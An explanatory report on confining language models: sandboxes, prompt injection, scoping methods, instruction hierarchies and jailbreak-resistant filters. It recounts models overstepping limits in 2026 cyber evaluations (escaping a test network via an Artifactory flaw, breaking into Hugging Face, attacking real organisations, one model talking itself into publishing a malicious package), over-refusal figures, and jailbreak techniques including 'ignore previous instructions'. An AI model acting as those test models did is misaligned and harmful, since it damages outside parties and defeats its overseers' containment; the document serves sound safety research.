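A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, and the untrusted code runs inside it with a complete operating system of its own. An attacker who takes over that operating system still has to find a way out, through a flaw in either the hypervisor, the program that divides up the real hardware, or the imitation disks and network cards. These are generally a smaller target than the Linux kernel, but not always a small one. A flaw called VENOM, disclosed in 2015, had been in the imitation floppy disk drive of the widely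 used program QEMU since 2004, although hardly any cloud servers needed a floppy drive. Amazon later wrote Firecracker, which imitates only a handful of devices, and uses it to run its customers' short programs.

All of these boundaries work the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the confined program, regardless of the model's training. They are much less useful for keeping a chatbot on its subject. A seccomp filter can stop a process from using the network, but if the process is allowed to send text to a customer, the filter can't distinguish an order confirmation from a Python lesson.

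### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Two companies disclosed in July 2026 that their models had reached real outside systems during tests of hacking ability. Both companies had removed some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, and relied on the test environments to contain them. The environments failed for different reasons.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its models broke out of a test environment that had no direct internet access. The one permitted network service let the models install software packages through Artifactory, another company's program for fetching and storing packages. The models found and used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, then exploited other weaknesses in OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and took solutions to the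 test from its production database. According to OpenAI, the models were fixated on solving the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which was responsible for much of the activity. In its later technical report, OpenAI describes earlier warning signs, including that agents began using Artifactory to communicate with one another in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. In terms of Lampson's rule of transitivity, OpenAI had treated Artifactory as a trusted program, which put a large and complicated program in the trusted computing base.

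OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models therefore did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet. They used well-known methods to attack real systems, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise.

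In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs its earlier search had missed. The open connection had gone unnoticed for months. Of the three organisations in the original report, the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

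With the boundary open, only the models' own conduct could limit the damage. Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real and published it. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into its target, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees the newest model's behaviour as a possible sign of progress, but cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

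Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That conclusion is convenient for the company that trained the models, and Opus 4.7's conduct fits it poorly. The sandbox boundary did fail for operational reasons, though. A better hypervisor would not have helped, because the sandbox was enforcing a policy that allowed network access. Someone needed to check from inside the environment that the internet was out of reach, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. OpenAI's environment might have passed the same check, since its models had to find a new flaw before they could reach the internet.

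### Stronger boundaries

The most thorough way to prevent a break is to prove that the code enforcing the boundary is correct. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. They specified what the kernel should do and used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the C code does exactly that. The proof took about 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that a program on a correctly configured seL4 system can read or change only what its capabilities allow.

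The kernel is small because file systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of them gains control of that process and whatever it can access, but not of the kernel. Linux includes all of these in its kernel, and nobody has proved anything comparable about it.

The seL4 proofs depend on assumptions, such as that the processor works as its manual describes and that the code that starts the machine is correct. They don't cover leaks through timing, so they don't rule out Spectre. They also don't cover whether the administrator granted the right capabilities. If Anthropic's tests had run on seL4 with the same mistaken network access, seL4 would have provided that access.

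A proof can also cover less than the one for seL4, which covers everything the kernel does. Sandboxes depend on many ordinary libraries, and proving that one of them can't make memory errors would remove a common way of breaking out, even if the proof showed nothing else about the library.

Attacking a boundary before relying on it is less rigorous than proving it correct, but it works on systems too large to prove. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes new offline environments with several layers of isolation, which the company had its strongest models attack. The agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Virtual machines are among the strongest boundaries in ordinary use, but a company with capable models can't rely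 on one alone.

If a boundary fails, the harm depends on what is on the other side. Browser makers responded to Spectre by moving other sites' data out of the process. Anthropic ran its tests on dedicated machines with no access to its customers' data or sensitive internal systems, so its models could not reach those even with the internet open. OpenAI's models, by contrast, could get from the test environment into the rest of the research network, and they found a way out from there. Passwords and access keys deserve particular care, because a program that finds one can use it without breaking any boundary.

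Restricting the environment also makes it less useful. OpenAI wrote in July that its stricter controls were slowing its research. A model that can't install packages can't do much ordinary programming. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how much realism to give up in safety tests, since a test without internet access may not show what a model would do if it had access.

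## Instructions and training that keep a language model to its task

A language model can usually tell an order confirmation from a Python lesson, which no system-call filter can do. Many companies therefore rely on the model itself to keep to its task, through its system prompt, its training or both. The model has to treat the company's instructions as binding and follow the customer's only within the limits those set.

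### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection, in which a model treats untrusted text as instructions, got its name in 2022. People who know web security often compare it to SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

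SQL is a language in which programs send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a name. If the visitor types SQL instead, the database may run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value for the blank, even if it contains SQL.

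A language model has no such blank. David C gives the example of recruitment software that instructs a model to score candidates' CVs, one of which contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the hidden sentence in one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to ignore instructions inside it, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself doesn't make, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

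David C therefore prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler at Tymshare was a confused deputy that better design could have fixed. But David C argues that developers can only make a model's confusion rarer and limit the damage, and that they should choose another technology if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. The article also warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly, a weakness shared by every denylist.

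Keeping a chatbot on its subject is harder in one respect than protecting the recruiter, whose software never needs to obey anything in a CV. An ordering bot has to follow a customer's request for no onions but should not follow the same customer's request for Python code. Both requests are instructions from the same person through the same channel, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't be enough for the bot to determine which to follow.

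David C explains why a model's design does not guarantee any boundary. Experiments are needed to measure how often a well-trained model gets the boundary wrong.

### Instructions, examples and preferences

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared the main ways of scoping a model, which means making it answer chosen kinds of requests and refuse all others. The simplest is a system prompt, which in this study named the permitted tasks and told the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." How well this works depends on how well earlier training taught the model to obey system prompts.

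Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. The developer collects permitted requests with good answers and forbidden requests with a refusal as the answer, then trains the model to reproduce those answers. If *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ are the tokens of the desired answer, training reduces

−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)].

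This quantity is zero when the model gives every desired token a probability of 1. The policy isn't part of the formula, so the model has to infer it from the examples, and several policies may fit them. If every forbidden example is an arithmetic problem, "refuse arithmetic" fits as well as "refuse everything except food orders". A model that learns to refuse arithmetic has in effect learned a denylist, so it will still answer a request for a poem.

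Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers to the same request. For a permitted request, the developer marks the real answer as better and the refusal as worse, and for a forbidden request the other way round. Training reduces

−log σ(β [log (*p*(better) / *p*₀(better)) − log (*p*(worse) / *p*₀(worse))]),

where *p* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model learns to favour the better answer more strongly than it originally did. The constant β controls how closely it must stay to the original model. Every pair contains a refusal, so the training also shows the model when refusing is a mistake.

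### Changing and reading activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer uses them to compute its own. The activations contain information about the subject of a request before the model starts its reply.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a way to train on the activations directly, which it used to stop models from giving dangerous answers. Yunis and colleagues adapted it to off-topic requests. Let *r*₀(*x*) be the original model's activations for request *x* at certain layers, and *r*(*x*) those of the model in training. For permitted requests, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

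*L*ₐ = ‖*r*(*x*) − *r*₀(*x*)‖²,

the squared distance between the new activations and the old ones. Keeping it small preserves the way the model handles permitted requests. For forbidden requests, the loss is

*L*ᵣ = max(0, cos(*r*(*x*), *r*₀(*x*))).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing the cosine turns the activations away from their old direction, and the loss reaches zero once they are at right angles to that direction. The later layers then receive activations that no longer lead to the usual answer. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two losses, with weights that change as it proceeds.

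The model's reply to a forbidden request is usually gibberish. Yunis and colleagues tested a model that was supposed to do only sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). When they asked it for a letter to its younger self, it wrote "words words TV" and kept repeating "TV". A company would have to catch such output and show the customer a proper message instead. That seems feasible, since *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* found that software can detect a tripped circuit breaker from the model's activations.

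A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to classify requests as in or out of scope, without changing the model. Yunis and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of a request, joined the averages into one list, and trained a small neural network to label the request as permitted or forbidden based on that list. Like a separate classifier that processes the text, a probe can block a request regardless of how the model would have replied. That makes it an architectural limit, although it too learns its rule from examples.

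### The comparison of 2024

Yunis and colleagues at IBM Research tested three models with seven or eight billion weights, from Mistral, IBM and Meta. They took most of their requests from a public collection of language tasks and sorted them into categories such as summarising, continuing a dialogue, and working out what a described function returns. A typical experiment used 2,048 permitted and 2,048 forbidden requests for training. They then tested each method on new requests, including some from categories absent from training.

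In one experiment, the Mistral model had to perform six kinds of classification and writing task. Its forbidden examples came from only two categories, mathematics problems and described functions. The unfamiliar requests were quiz questions and general requests, such as requests for recipes. All the methods in the table also used the system prompt.

| Method | Score on permitted tasks | Permitted requests refused | Familiar forbidden requests refused | Unfamiliar forbidden requests refused |
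|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Probe | – | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The fine-tuned model did the permitted tasks best and hardly ever refused them, but it refused fewer unfamiliar forbidden requests than the model with only a system prompt. Suppose people send 1,000 forbidden requests, half of them of familiar kinds. The fine-tuned model answers 385, of which 25 are familiar and 360 unfamiliar. The model answers 440 with the system prompt alone, about 105 with circuit breakers, all of them unfamiliar, and 45 with the probe.

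The ranking changes when permitted requests are counted too. If the same service also receives 10,000 permitted requests, the probe refuses 1,900 of them, circuit breakers refuse about 1,000, and the fine-tuned model refuses about 100. A restaurant would probably rather let its assistant answer some Python questions than have it refuse nearly one in five permitted requests. A clinical research platform, whose assistant could break regulations with a single answer, might choose differently.

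The poor result for fine-tuning comes from an experiment with little variety in the forbidden examples. When the researchers swapped the roles, permitting mathematics and described functions and forbidding the other six kinds, fine-tuning refused 52% of unfamiliar requests instead of 28%. In other experiments, fine-tuning improved greatly when they drew the same number of forbidden examples from more categories. Quantity mattered less than variety, and most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Circuit breakers did best when variety was low, but they were hard to tune, and small changes in training length could ruin them. The researchers recommended starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

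Yunis and colleagues also compared the activations before and after training, token by token. Fine-tuning and DPO changed them only near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. A model starts its reply from the last position in the prompt, so a change there is enough to make it begin with "I cannot". But after fine-tuning or DPO, the model still processes the rest of the request as it did before, so anything that disturbs the last few positions may bring back the original answer. The researchers call these gaps "cracks" that an attacker can exploit. The evidence comes from one model, and on unfamiliar requests even circuit breakers changed the activations much less.

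When the researchers tried prompts designed to get around the limits, none of the methods was "even close to perfect", though circuit breakers and the probe generally worked better than the system prompt or fine-tuning.

### Off-topic requests to newer models

The models in that study were small even for 2024. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger models, confined only by system prompts. The researchers wrote prompts for 21 imaginary assistants, such as a bank's helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, with examples and rules for resisting manipulation. The researchers then sent each assistant legitimate questions, plain off-topic questions from a collection of school and university exams, and the same off-topic questions after another model had disguised them as part of the assistant's job. The table shows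 percentages for the English tests.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
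| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

With a system prompt, the best models of 2025 refused nearly all off-topic questions and few legitimate ones, which none of the 2024 methods had achieved with the Mistral model. Better models explain only part of the difference, because the two studies used different requests and Lei and colleagues wrote much more thorough prompts. Exam questions are also easier to recognise as off-topic at a bank than most things a customer might ask. Still, the gap between refusal rates of 42% and 95% or more is large, and the three companies have since released stronger models.

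The cheaper models did much worse, and a company paying for millions of short conversations has a reason to choose them. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than nine in ten plain off-topic questions but refused most of the disguised ones, perhaps because they looked like the manipulation it had been warned about in its prompt. GPT-4o mini erred the other way, refusing over a third of legitimate questions.

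The strongest models scored high, but a determined user could still get them to answer requests outside their jobs. Lei and colleagues did this with ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by further disguising programming questions. They withheld the details of how they did it.

The effect of letting a model reason before it answers depended heavily on the model. In English, five of seven Qwen-3 models refused fewer plain off-topic questions with reasoning switched on, and the 32B version's refusal rate fell from 97% to 38%. The researchers suggest that a model may reason its way into accepting a request. But the 30B version's refusal rate rose from 82% to nearly 100% on plain off-topic questions and from 24% to 93% on disguised ones.

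One failure also made others more likely. In a test with a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% just after it had answered a disguised one. The earlier exchange stays in the prompt and influences later answers. Lampson required confined programs to keep nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot that followed this rule by starting each request with a fresh prompt would avoid the problem, but it would also lose information it needs from earlier in the conversation, such as what a customer had just ordered.

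Lei and colleagues found that a simple change, adding a reminder of the system prompt after the customer's text, partly fixed the problem. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. GPT-5 improved from 63% to 73%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, began refusing 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%, so a company would have to test such a reminder on its own model before using it.

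### Training a model to rank its instructions

A system prompt can limit a customer only if the model gives it priority over the customer's instructions. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an explicit ranking of instructions, and most large developers now do something similar. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current order, in which the model's provider comes first, followed by the product's developer, the user, and tool outputs.

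They define the ranking with sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions from source *i*, counting from the highest rank. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if none does.

Suppose a restaurant allows its bot to talk only about orders. If a customer asks it to reply in Spanish, the bot can follow both instructions, so it should talk about orders in Spanish. If the customer asks for a Python program, no reply satisfies both instructions, so the bot should ignore the customer's. No program works out which replies satisfy both instructions while the bot is running, so training has to make the model reply as if one did.

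*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can still give a user's request more weight internally than the instruction that should override it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests thirteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on instructions with numbered privilege levels. These finer rankings have the same weakness, because the numbers and the rule that lower numbers take priority are themselves text in the prompt and work only to the extent that the model follows them.

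Such training can easily make a model refuse too much. A model that always refuses to discuss passwords will never reveal a secret one, but it will also refuse when the password isn't secret. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) tries to prevent this by mixing requests that conflict with the system prompt and requests that don't. Another model creates the conflicts by rewriting half of the users' requests, and the model in training has to work out whether there is a conflict and reject only the part that causes it.

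Guo and colleagues object that this method uses fixed attacks and can still make a model refuse acceptable requests. While they trained GPT-5-Mini, a second model kept devising new attacks on its current version. The rules were simple, such as never revealing a PIN or always replying in a certain format, so that a short program could check each reply. The model being trained could have manipulated an AI judge. Some training requests only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

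After the training, GPT-5-Mini resolved 94.1% of conflicts correctly, up from 84.1%, averaged over 16 tests. Many of these tests involved rules and conversations unlike those in the training. In conversations where users had tried to override a developer's instructions, for example, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The model kept its ability in science and mathematics but became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style also dropped.

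The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model, with bonuses for success, and let them revise their attacks after each failure. These testers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% after the training, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version. When a second copy of the model checked the replies, the success rate fell to 7.1%.

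A threefold reduction is a real improvement, but a public chatbot has many users, and one who finds an attack that works can share it with the others. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished version of GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate was low at first and rose during training. The same version of GPT-5-Mini had scored a perfect 1.00 on a fixed set of prompt injections, up from 0.44. Fixed tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is against attackers who adapt.

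These experiments tested rules such as keeping a password secret, and none measured whether a shopping bot stays on topic. They are relevant to scoping because an off-topic request also puts the user in conflict with the developer, but the improvement may differ in size.

### Probes near the boundary

Researchers have also improved the probes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, tried a simple probe on each layer of a model and kept the layer that best separated permitted from forbidden requests. They then set its threshold using permitted requests that it had not seen in training. If the deployer is willing to refuse a share ε of legitimate requests and sets the threshold with *M* examples, the chance of refusing a new legitimate request is at most

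ε + 1/(*M* + 1).

With ε at 5% and 1,000 examples, this is about 5.1%. The guarantee applies only if future customers write like those in the examples, and it puts no limit on how many forbidden requests get through.

That number depended on how similar the forbidden requests were to the permitted ones. The probe refused every text of a completely different kind. When the permitted subject was travel, it refused 94% of banking questions. It refused 40% of requests from a kind of task it had not been trained on. When some banking questions were permitted and closely related ones were not, it refused only 4% of the forbidden ones, no better than chance. The same method did far better on banking questions in a separate comparison on Llama 2 alone, so the 4% may not be typical of narrow boundaries. The seven models in the wider tests were also small and fairly old.

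Some other kinds of probe failed in a different way. Li and colleagues had a model reword permitted banking questions without changing their meaning. A probe that measured how far each question was from the usual ones refused all the reworded questions because their wording was unfamiliar.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a detector that needs no examples of forbidden requests. It translates a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as a topic, and learns which features usually follow one another from layer to layer when a request is permitted. It treats a request that produces an unusual sequence as out of scope. Like an allowlist, it does not require anyone to anticipate what customers might ask. The detector worked well for broad subjects, but it did much worse with the smaller of the two models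 on a collection of 150 narrowly defined kinds of request. The researchers think the features were too coarse to tell similar requests apart.

Software can also alter a model's activations while it runs, which is called activation steering. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, tested this on four small models that answer questions about images. When only biology questions were permitted, the models refused at most 2.5% of out-of-scope questions with system prompts, and between 25.5% and 90.5% after fine-tuning. Steering towards refusal raised the figure to 95% for one model, but that model also refused 97% of permitted questions until the researchers added a gate that switches steering off for them. The gate reduced those refusals to 0.5%. Building such a gate involves the same difficulty as building a probe, because it has to recognise which questions are permitted.

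### What fixed rules cannot judge

In a forum post on scoping, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues argue that deployers should adopt the security principle of denying everything by default. They point out that any fragment of a prompt can influence a model enough to override earlier instructions, and conclude that system prompts can't guarantee anything. They also wrote that current models can't resist conversations that drift from their system prompts. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 suggest that this claim now overstates the problem in ordinary use, though still nobody can guarantee that a model will resist.

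A firewall can easily deny by default because it can compare an address with a list. A language model's deployer can't foresee every sentence a user will write, so whether a request belongs to the job has to be judged from its meaning. *OffTopicEval* includes exam questions that another model has reworded in the vocabulary of a job such as payroll. A rule that looks for payroll words would let the payroll versions through. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of these disguised questions, although nobody had listed the disguises in advance.

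Understanding also helps a model avoid needless refusals. One of Guo and colleagues' prompts contains a password and a statement that it isn't confidential, but a rule against revealing passwords would still block the reply. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's score on such cases from 79% to 100%, although its score on a similar test from other researchers hardly changed. When the researchers left the harmless lookalikes out of the training, the model refused far more often, so it had learned the difference from those examples.

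A model can try to satisfy two conflicting instructions at once. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, the system prompt bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for its definition. The model explains what a "picture element" is and avoids the banned word except in the phrase "pixels per inch". A fixed rule would have caught that exception, but it could only have blocked the question or deleted the word from the answer.

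## Filters on what goes in and what comes out

A filter is a classifier, separate from the model that talks to the customer, that checks what the customer writes, what the model replies, or both, and can block either. Like a probe, it is an architectural limit. The filter is often a language model too, retrained to return a score instead of text. This lets a company use a language model's ability to interpret meaning without relying on the model that talks to the customer.

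### From request to reply

Suppose a customer asks a restaurant's bot for a Python program. The surrounding software first sends the message to an input filter, which returns a score between 0 and 1 estimating how likely the message is to break the policy. If the score exceeds the company's threshold, the software sends a fixed refusal and the model never runs. Otherwise the model starts its reply, and an output filter scores the reply. A lower threshold blocks more forbidden requests but also more legitimate ones.

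Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still producing it, so an output filter can't wait for the end. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a filter from Anthropic that gives a new score after every token. The score *s*ₜ estimates, from the first *t* tokens, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The software stops the reply as soon as any score passes the threshold, so what counts is the highest score so far, *m*ₜ. Training on *m*ₜ alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provides any correction. The researchers therefore trained the filter on the mixture

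(1 − ω) *s*ₜ + ω *m*ₜ,

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In a test on 10,000 attempts to get dangerous answers, the filter stopped 117 replies too late, after harmful information had already appeared.

The software that carries out the filter's decisions can also fail. During one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. A more accurate filter would not have prevented this.

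A topic filter checks whether a request belongs to the bot's job, while a harm filter looks for dangerous content whatever the job is. A question about drug doses may pass a pharmacy bot's topic filter and still be dangerous. A restaurant that wants its bot to stick to orders needs a topic filter, because a harm filter would let through a request for a sorting program in Python. However, the most thoroughly tested filters are harm filters.

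### An off-topic detector

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a topic filter developed at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. The filter classifies a user's message as relevant or irrelevant to a bot's system prompt. Because the system prompt is one of its inputs, the same filter can serve many bots without retraining.

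Companies rarely have real conversations to learn from before a bot launches, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages. About half the messages were off-topic. They trained two small filters on some of these pairs and tested them on 17,201 others.

| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Flagged messages that really were off-topic |
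|---|---|---|
| Filter that processes prompt and message together | 99% | 99% |
| Filter that processes them separately at first | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | 94% |
| Untrained measure of similarity in meaning | 42% | 97% |

Both trained filters could check about 2,000 messages a minute on a modest graphics processor, so speed is not much of an obstacle. The accuracy figures are less certain, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages. The filters did about as well on messages from other models, but real customers may write differently. The researchers also tested the filters on a public collection of harmful requests, which they paired with unrelated system prompts. The filter that had done better before, catching 99% of off-topic messages, caught 83% of these, while the other caught 99%.

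### When off-topic requests are rare

Half the messages in the Singapore test were off-topic, but a real bot probably receives a far smaller share. The second filter in the table caught 95% of off-topic messages, and its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate ones. Suppose a bot with this filter receives 10,000 requests, of which 2% are off-topic. The filter would catch 190 of the 200 off-topic requests, but it would also refuse about 98 of the 9,800 legitimate ones.

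So 98 of the 288 refusals, about a third, go to customers who did nothing wrong. If π is the share of requests that are off-topic, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of refusals that are correct is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

The share of flagged requests that are actually off-topic is 99% when half of all requests are off-topic, 66% when 2% are, and about 9% when one in a thousand is. To reach 99% when 2% of requests are off-topic, the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 5,000.

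The company has avoided 190 irrelevant replies, most of which would have cost it very little, but it has also turned away 98 people who may have wanted to order lunch. A restaurant could easily lose money this way. It could raise the threshold, which would let through more requests about Python, or have the bot ask customers to rephrase before refusing them.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

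Anthropic built its filters to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous subject, because someone without expertise could use one to get help with a whole project.

The training data comes from a constitution, a set of written rules that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons has a short list of forbidden content, such as acquiring or producing certain restricted chemicals, and a much longer list of permitted content, including school chemistry, cooking and the colours of fireworks. For each entry, a model that lacks the usual training to refuse requests writes example requests and answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known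 jailbreaks. The researchers add newly generated attacks and harmless text, and train the filters on the whole collection. If the policy changes, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

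A later version used smaller filters, a longer permitted list and new thresholds. Its filters cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 5,000. The participants did not attack this version. It refused far less than the one they did attack, so their hours of failed attempts are weak evidence of its security.

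In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public demonstration in which participants tried to get a model protected by filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have had to follow the instructions to find out.

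### The successor and later attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the earlier design found 13 high-risk flaws, each of which let attackers get substantially detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The input filter had checked only the request and the output filter only the reply, so attackers could get past both when the request and reply each looked harmless alone but were dangerous together.

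Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that checks the reply together with the request. This more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious flaws, but it cost 50% more to run. To save money, the researchers put a cheap check in front of it. In the final system, a probe monitors every conversation while the model writes and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final score for those conversations combines the probe's score and the classifier's. During a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations. It can raise false alarms often because they lead only to a second check.

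| | Earlier design | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by attackers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk flaws found | 13 | 1 |
| Flaws per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost, with the earlier design at 100 | 100 | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the saving in compute. Anthropic says the successor adds about 1% to the compute used by one of its large models. It also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from the new architecture. Security probably improved too, but by how much is uncertain. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three or four expected at the earlier design's rate, and the difference could be partly luck. They found no universal jailbreak in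 about 1,700 hours, although outside experts using automated tools had found some in an intermediate version.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a later paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5. The run against Anthropic's filters took about 660,000 queries and cost roughly $330. AISI had spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

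### Narrow subjects and broad ones

Harm filters can achieve refusal rates as low as 0.05% partly because hardly anyone asks about chemical weapons, and most ordinary requests are about unrelated subjects. The forbidden subject is also small enough that a few rules can describe it and a model can generate examples from every part of it. Only related subjects, such as legitimate chemistry, need special care, and the filters did refuse more requests about those.

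A filter that blocks everything except burritos reverses these proportions. Its forbidden subjects include poetry, tax law, Python and almost everything else, so no set of examples can represent them well. A filter could instead learn what orders look like and block the rest, but many real customers make requests at the edges of that subject. One may ask how many burritos to buy for fourteen colleagues, which takes some arithmetic, and another may want the ingredients translated. The filter has to allow arithmetic and translation in these cases and block them in others, whereas a chemical weapons filter rarely has to make such exceptions.

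Anthropic had similar difficulty blocking a broad subject when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's filters stopped almost all biology questions, because useful and dangerous research often involve the same work. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic diverted about 85% fewer requests after rewriting the constitution in more detail with expert advice. The filters still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. A restaurant is unlikely to put as much work into defining which subjects its model can discuss.

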